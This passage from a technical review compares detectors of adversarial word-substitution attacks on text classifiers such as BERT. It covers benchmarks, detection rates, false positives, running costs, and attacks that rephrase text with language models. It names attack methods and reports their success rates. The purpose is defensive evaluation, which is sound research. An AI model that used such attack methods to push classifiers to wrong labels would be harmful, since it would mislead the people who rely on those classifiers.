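Researchers usually build the test sets with TextAttack, an open-source library of ready-made attacks and trained victim models. The texts usually come from AG News, IMDB, Yelp or SST-2. Researchers attack only texts that the victim model labels correctly, discard attacks that fail to change the label, and often add about as many clean texts as there are successful attacks.

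Running the attacks takes a long time. Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 examples from IMDB with TF-adj, the stricter version of TextFooler. They published their examples as a benchmark, together with their detector RDE, so that others would not have to repeat the work. The benchmark covers the four datasets above, four attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj) and four victim models (BERT, RoBERTa, a CNN and an LSTM).

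The benchmark offers two ways to draw a test set. In the first, researchers attack one group of sentences and take the clean examples from a separate group, which lets them choose the ratio of clean to attacked text. In the second, both come from the same group, so many sentences appear alongside their attacked versions, and the ratio depends on how often the attack succeeds. The choice hardly affects TPR10. Against TextFooler on IMDB, with BERT as the victim model, RDE caught 96.6% of attacks in the first design and 96.8% in the second.

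Discarding failed attacks matters more, because success rates differ so widely. The table shows them for BERT.

| Attack | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99% | 81% | 96% |
| PWWS | 97% | 57% | 87% |
| BAE | 64% | 14% | 61% |
| TF-adj | 11% | 5% | 5% |

A test of BAE on AG News therefore uses only about one in seven of the attacked items. Their labels were probably the least secure before the attack, which may make these items easier to detect.

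### STAKEOUT and the spread behind an average

Colombo and colleagues extended this benchmark in STAKEOUT, which they published with their detector LAROUSSE. STAKEOUT has nine attacks, three datasets (SST-2, AG News and IMDB) and two victim models (BERT and RoBERTa). The five added attacks include DeepWordBug, TextBugger and another attack that inserts typing errors. Colombo and colleagues repeated every test with ten random draws, giving 270 measurements per victim model for each detector.

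The LAROUSSE results give the share of clean sentences flagged when the cut-off catches 90% of attacks, instead of TPR10. With RoBERTa as the victim model, LAROUSSE had an average AUC of 93.4% but flagged 29.0% of clean sentences at that detection rate.

The standard deviation around that average is about 22 percentage points. On SST-2, the false-positive rate ranged from below 10% for TF-adj to above 70% for the attack that inserts typing errors. The TF-adj figure may be based on very few examples. Yoo and colleagues left TF-adj out of their SST-2 tests because it produced only about 80 successful attacks from 1,700 sentences.

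Detection also depends on the victim model. One word-replacement attack was hard to detect when it targeted BERT, but when the same attack targeted RoBERTa, LAROUSSE detected it with an AUC above 96%.

Even the random choice of clean sentences changed the false-positive rate by more than 30 points for two of the attacks on IMDB. AUC varied much less between draws, probably because it averages over all pairs of sentences. The cut-off that catches 90% of attacks depends on the attacks hardest to detect. If a few of them have scores typical of clean text, the cut-off has to move to where clean scores are most common, and false positives rise quickly. Two groups could therefore test the same detector on the same attacks and report quite different false-positive rates.

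### Seven detectors on the same benchmark

Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with six other detectors on Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. They used BERT as the victim model, with three of the datasets and all four attacks, for a total of 12 settings. The table shows TPR10 / AUC for four of these settings, then the average TPR10 across all 12, all as percentages.

| Detector | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BAE | Yelp, PWWS | IMDB, TF-adj | Average TPR10 |
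|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5 / 88.6 | 23.0 / 66.3 | 37.6 / 74.8 | 24.6 / 68.5 | 35.4 |
| Plain Gaussian | 78.3 / 93.5 | 68.3 / 91.2 | 41.2 / 66.3 | 91.9 / 95.8 | 64.3 |
| FGWS | 82.4 / 84.2 | 65.0 / 71.6 | 88.9 / 91.0 | 72.6 / 78.4 | 77.1 |
| RDE | 95.8 / 97.1 | 89.6 / 95.3 | 83.8 / 94.4 | 98.7 / 98.0 | 92.2 |
| GradMask | 95.4 / 96.4 | 90.6 / 94.5 | 94.8 / 97.3 | 96.2 / 95.9 | 95.1 |
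| WDR | 96.5 / 97.2 | 91.4 / 95.8 | 94.5 / 96.7 | 98.2 / 96.8 | 95.8 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5 / 98.4 | 98.1 / 97.8 | 97.6 / 98.6 | 96.3 / 96.5 | 98.4 |

The perplexity detector flags text to which GPT-2, an older language model, assigns low probability. It doesn't use the victim model, so its poor results suggest that odd wording alone is a weak sign of an attack. Like RDE, the plain Gaussian detector measures how far an embedding lies from its class, but it lacks RDE's two corrections.

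RTD-Guard has the highest AUC and the highest or joint highest TPR10 in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception is TF-adj on IMDB, where RDE and WDR do better on both measures. TF-adj's stricter checks should produce replacements that look less out of place, but this can't fully explain RTD-Guard's weaker result there, because it caught every TF-adj attack on AG News and Yelp.

FGWS, which replaces rare words with common ones, does well only when attacks use rare words. Its average TPR10 across the three datasets falls from 89.4% against PWWS to 63.2% against BAE. Its AUC against BAE on AG News is 71.6%, but would have been at least 74% if the 35% of attacks it missed had been mixed evenly among the clean items it accepted. Many missed attacks must therefore score lower than typical clean text. This could happen when replacing a word raises the model's confidence in the attacker's label, because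 FGWS then gives a negative score.

Part of RTD-Guard's lead over RDE comes from the lower average that Zhu and colleagues got when they ran RDE themselves. On Yelp, they report a TPR10 of 83.8% against PWWS and 90.4% against BAE, while Yoo and colleagues had reported 92.7% and 97.1%. The results also differ for BAE and TF-adj on AG News. With the original figures, RDE's average rises from 92.2% to 95.3%, about level with GradMask and WDR. RTD-Guard would still lead, but by about three points instead of six.

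Zhu and colleagues also report F1 scores. Some of RTD-Guard's are too high to come from a 10% false-positive rate, while RDE's are consistent with that rate, so TPR10 and AUC give a fairer comparison.

A high detection rate doesn't show how many attacks get through, because attacks differ in how often they succeed. Suppose an attacker tries BAE on 1,000 news items that BERT labels correctly. About 140 attacks succeed, and RTD-Guard misses about three of them. If the attacker tries TextFooler on 1,000 film reviews, about 990 attacks succeed and RTD-Guard misses about 15. The detection rates are almost the same (98.1% and 98.5%), but five times as many attacks get through in the second case.

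The comparison leaves out SST-2, the benchmark's only dataset of short sentences. The median SST-2 sentence has 16 words, so RTD-Guard's five masks could hide nearly a third of it. Other detectors do much worse on this dataset. With BERT as the victim model, RDE caught 48.0% of BAE attacks on SST-2, compared with 93.8% on IMDB. FGWS caught 79.9% of PWWS attacks on SST-2, while RDE caught 54.3%.

### MLMD's results in 48 settings

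MLMD, which masks and refills one word at a time, is missing from that comparison. Its developers tested it on three datasets with four victim models and four attacks, making 48 settings. In the 2025 version of the results, Zhang and colleagues compare it with FGWS, WDR and GradMask. MLMD had the highest accuracy in 42 settings and was at most half a point behind the best detector in five of the other six.

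The table shows accuracy averaged over the 16 settings for each dataset. It omits FGWS, which Zhang and colleagues tested only on the two whole-word attacks.

| Dataset | MLMD | WDR | GradMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.9% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| IMDB | 92.2% | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| SST-2 | 83.2% | 73.2% | 74.6% |

MLMD's lead over WDR is largest on SST-2, but MLMD is also least accurate there. GradMask's averages are low mainly because it did badly with the CNN and the LSTM, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

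The FGWS result for PWWS attacks on IMDB, with ALBERT as the victim model, is uncertain. The 2023 results give an accuracy of 81.2% and an F1 score of 83.9%, but the 2025 results give 71.2% and 64.9%. Assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked reviews, FGWS would have caught 98% of attacks and flagged 36% of clean reviews under the 2023 figures, compared with 53% and 11% under the 2025 figures. The later false-positive rate is closer to the roughly 13% implied by the results for TextFooler attacks on the same dataset and model. MLMD's accuracy is 94.7% in both sets of results, so it leads either way.

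These tests don't show whether MLMD or RTD-Guard is better. With BERT as the victim model and TextFooler as the attack, MLMD's F1 score is 98.5% on AG News and RTD-Guard's is 94.9%. On IMDB, MLMD scores 94.7% and RTD-Guard scores 94.8%. But Zhang and colleagues chose MLMD's cut-off using attacked text and paired each attacked text with its own original. The victim model had labelled all of these originals correctly, so the test left out the misclassified clean sentences that often cause false alarms. The benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used for RTD-Guard includes such sentences.

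### Running time and the number of classifier calls

Zhu and colleagues timed the detectors on 2,444 AG News examples from the TextFooler test, using a single graphics card.

| Method | Total time | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 8.9 s | 3.6 ms |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 s | 14.4 ms |
| Plain Gaussian | 40.6 s | 16.6 ms |
| RDE | 63.9 s | 26.1 ms |
| FGWS | 78.3 s | 32.0 ms |
| Perplexity | 123.1 s | 50.4 ms |
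| GradMask | 168.3 s | 68.9 ms |
| WDR | 384.1 s | 157.2 ms |

The RTD-Guard paper describes the method's running time as "only marginally above" that of the classifier, but it is four times as long. Two classifier calls per item take 17.8 of the 35.3 seconds, and the discriminator that looks for replaced words takes the other 17.5. A smaller discriminator reduces the total to 28.8 seconds but misses more BAE attacks.

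GradMask also classifies each text twice, and Zhu and colleagues attribute its longer time to computing gradients. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so two classifications and one backward pass should take roughly 36 seconds. Much of the measured 168.3 seconds may therefore come from how the program was written, for example from handling items one at a time.

WDR masks each word in turn, so an item with $n$ words requires $n + 1$ classifier calls, including one for the unaltered text. The median AG News item has 44 words and therefore needs 45 calls. At 8.9 seconds for each round of calls, WDR should take about 400 seconds, close to the measured 384.1.

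The number of calls therefore matters more as texts get longer. For a text of $n$ words, MLMD makes $3n + 1$ calls, and GradMLMD, which refills only 30% of the words, makes $3\lceil 0.3n \rceil + 1$. The next table applies these formulas to a text of median length in each of three datasets.

| Detector | SST-2 (16 words) | AG News (44 words) | IMDB (161 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
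| RTD-Guard, GradMask | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GradMLMD | 16 | 43 | 148 |
| WDR | 17 | 45 | 162 |
| MLMD | 49 | 133 | 484 |

GradMLMD needs slightly fewer calls than WDR, but it also has to run a masked language model. VoteTRANS can need even more calls than MLMD if it tries more than three replacements per word. Zhu and colleagues left VoteTRANS out of their comparison of detection rates because it would have taken too long to run.

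Running time grows faster than these counts, because each call also takes longer on a longer text. A defender can process the copies in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. If an outside company runs the classifier and charges per call, checking one film review of median length with MLMD would cost as much as classifying 484 reviews.

### Unusual text that nobody has attacked

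The clean examples in these tests come from the same dataset as the attacked ones. A deployed classifier will also receive out-of-distribution text, which differs from its training text even though nobody has tampered with it. A film-review classifier might receive a restaurant review or a news item. A detector may flag such text because it is unfamiliar.

Chiang and Lee (2022) argue in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* that a system should treat the two kinds of text differently. It can try to undo the changes to an attacked text and then classify it, but it shouldn't classify an out-of-distribution text, because the available labels may not make sense for it. A detector that only separates normal from abnormal text doesn't give the system enough information to choose between these responses.

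To find out how the two differ, Chiang and Lee compared 500 ordinary texts with 500 from another dataset and 500 attacked ones. They used IMDB, SST-2 and AG News in turn as the ordinary text, and took the attacks from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. The victim models were 12-layer versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Each layer computes a new embedding from the previous one.

Word counts didn't reliably separate the three groups. The attacks replaced less than a quarter of the words, so attacked texts had much the same vocabulary as ordinary ones. Texts from another dataset often had a different vocabulary, but not always.

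Chiang and Lee found a clearer pattern in the embeddings. In each layer, they scored a text by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class of training text, using one covariance matrix for all classes. Texts from another dataset were already unusually far away in the first layer. Attacked texts looked ordinary in that layer, still overlapped heavily with ordinary text in the tenth, and became easier to distinguish only in the last two. This makes sense because substituting a synonym barely changes what kind of text a sentence is, and an attacker chooses the synonym for its effect on the final label.

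Some texts from other datasets became more similar to ordinary texts by the last layer. With a classifier trained on IMDB, this happened to SST-2 sentences and Yelp reviews, which also express positive or negative opinions. News items remained distinct at every layer.

Detectors that use only the last layer, such as RDE, may mistake off-topic text for attacked text. In that layer, a news item sent to a film-review classifier may be as far from the training text as an attacked review. The first layer could help tell them apart, because only the news item should look unusual in both layers.

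Chiang and Lee use this difference in a two-step detector. It first uses the embeddings to remove out-of-distribution texts. It then looks for attacks among the rest using the victim model's confidence, which tends to be lower for attacked text. They report that the detector separated out-of-distribution, attacked and normal texts very well. The second step would probably work less well against attacks that continue past the decision boundary, because they raise the model's confidence.

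Even a small amount of unusual text could produce many false alarms. Suppose 5% of clean messages are out of distribution, and a detector flags 60% of those but only 10% of the others. Of 1,000 clean messages, it would flag 30 of the 50 unusual ones and 95 of the 950 ordinary ones, so 5% of the messages would produce 24% of the false alarms. These percentages are invented, but a test that takes all its clean examples from one dataset can't measure the real ones.

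### Failed and rare attacks

An attacker who can't query the victim model won't know which edits will work, so a real system will also receive attacks that fail. Failed attacks don't change the label, but an altered review can still mislead a company about what its customers think.

When Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks among the texts to detect, AUC hardly changed for TextFooler and PWWS, which rarely fail on most datasets, but fell sharply for BAE and TF-adj, which fail often. Part of this fall is unavoidable because some failed attempts are identical or nearly identical to the original sentence. Yoo and colleagues therefore warn that a low detection rate in this kind of test doesn't necessarily mean the attack is clever.

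Successful attacks may also be much rarer in real use than in most tests, and few published comparisons report what share of alarms would be correct at that lower rate.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows which detector is in use can make it less effective, but most of the results above come from attacks designed without that knowledge.

Yoo and colleagues' main defence of RDE against stronger attacks is brief retraining on attacks already caught. In four tests on IMDB, this recovered about a third to two-thirds of the AUC that RDE had lost to those attacks. They also expect people, or other kinds of detectors, to detect the extra errors in sentences altered enough to evade RDE. The perplexity detector's AUC rose against the stronger attacks, which supports using more than one kind of score.

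Colombo and colleagues' detector, LAROUSSE, uses a score without a usable gradient, but this doesn't stop attacks that work without gradients. They found that the perplexity detector did about as well as LAROUSSE against DeepWordBug and one synonym attack, and they suggest that combining scores could produce a stronger detector.

### Large language models as classifiers

The victim models in these comparisons are small by current standards. Zhu and colleagues tested only BERT, and Zhang and colleagues tested BERT, ALBERT, a CNN and an LSTM. Many companies could now give a large language model an instruction such as "label this review positive or negative" instead of training a classifier. Both groups leave large language models to future work, so their detection rates may not apply to models used this way.

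Some detectors would be hard to use with a large model that a company sells access to. RDE and LAROUSSE need embeddings, which the company may not provide. GradMask and RTD-Guard need a confidence for each label, and the model may return only the label. MLMD and VoteTRANS need only labels, but they make many calls to the model, and each call is expensive.

Masking could also affect most large language models differently, because they were not trained to handle a special mask marker as BERT was. A defender could delete the suspicious words instead, which worked almost as well as masking when RTD-Guard protected BERT. That result may not hold for a large language model, and the defender would have to choose the cut-off again in any case.

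Language models can also write the attacks. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier tests in which a language model rephrased whole sentences. One such attack fooled BERT in 15.7% of cases in a study of misinformation. Another fooled HateBERT, a version of BERT for detecting hate speech, in 90.7%. Zhu and colleagues left out attacks that rewrite whole sentences because they tend to have low success rates and change the meaning. The HateBERT result suggests that low success can no longer be assumed. A rewritten sentence may also read naturally throughout, leaving RTD-Guard no odd word to find.

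A defender can use the same ability. Chai and colleagues ask a large language model to paraphrase an incoming text several times, then average the classifier's predictions for that text and its paraphrases. They reason that the classifier labelled the text correctly before the attack, so it should also label most paraphrases of it correctly. Each paraphrase can replace all of the attacker's words at once, whereas each of MLMD's copies replaces only one word.

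The system corrects the label without flagging the text as attacked. But a detector could use the same rewritten versions as local samples and compare their labels with the incoming text's label. Like existing detectors, it would also flag some clean texts that the classifier had mislabelled.
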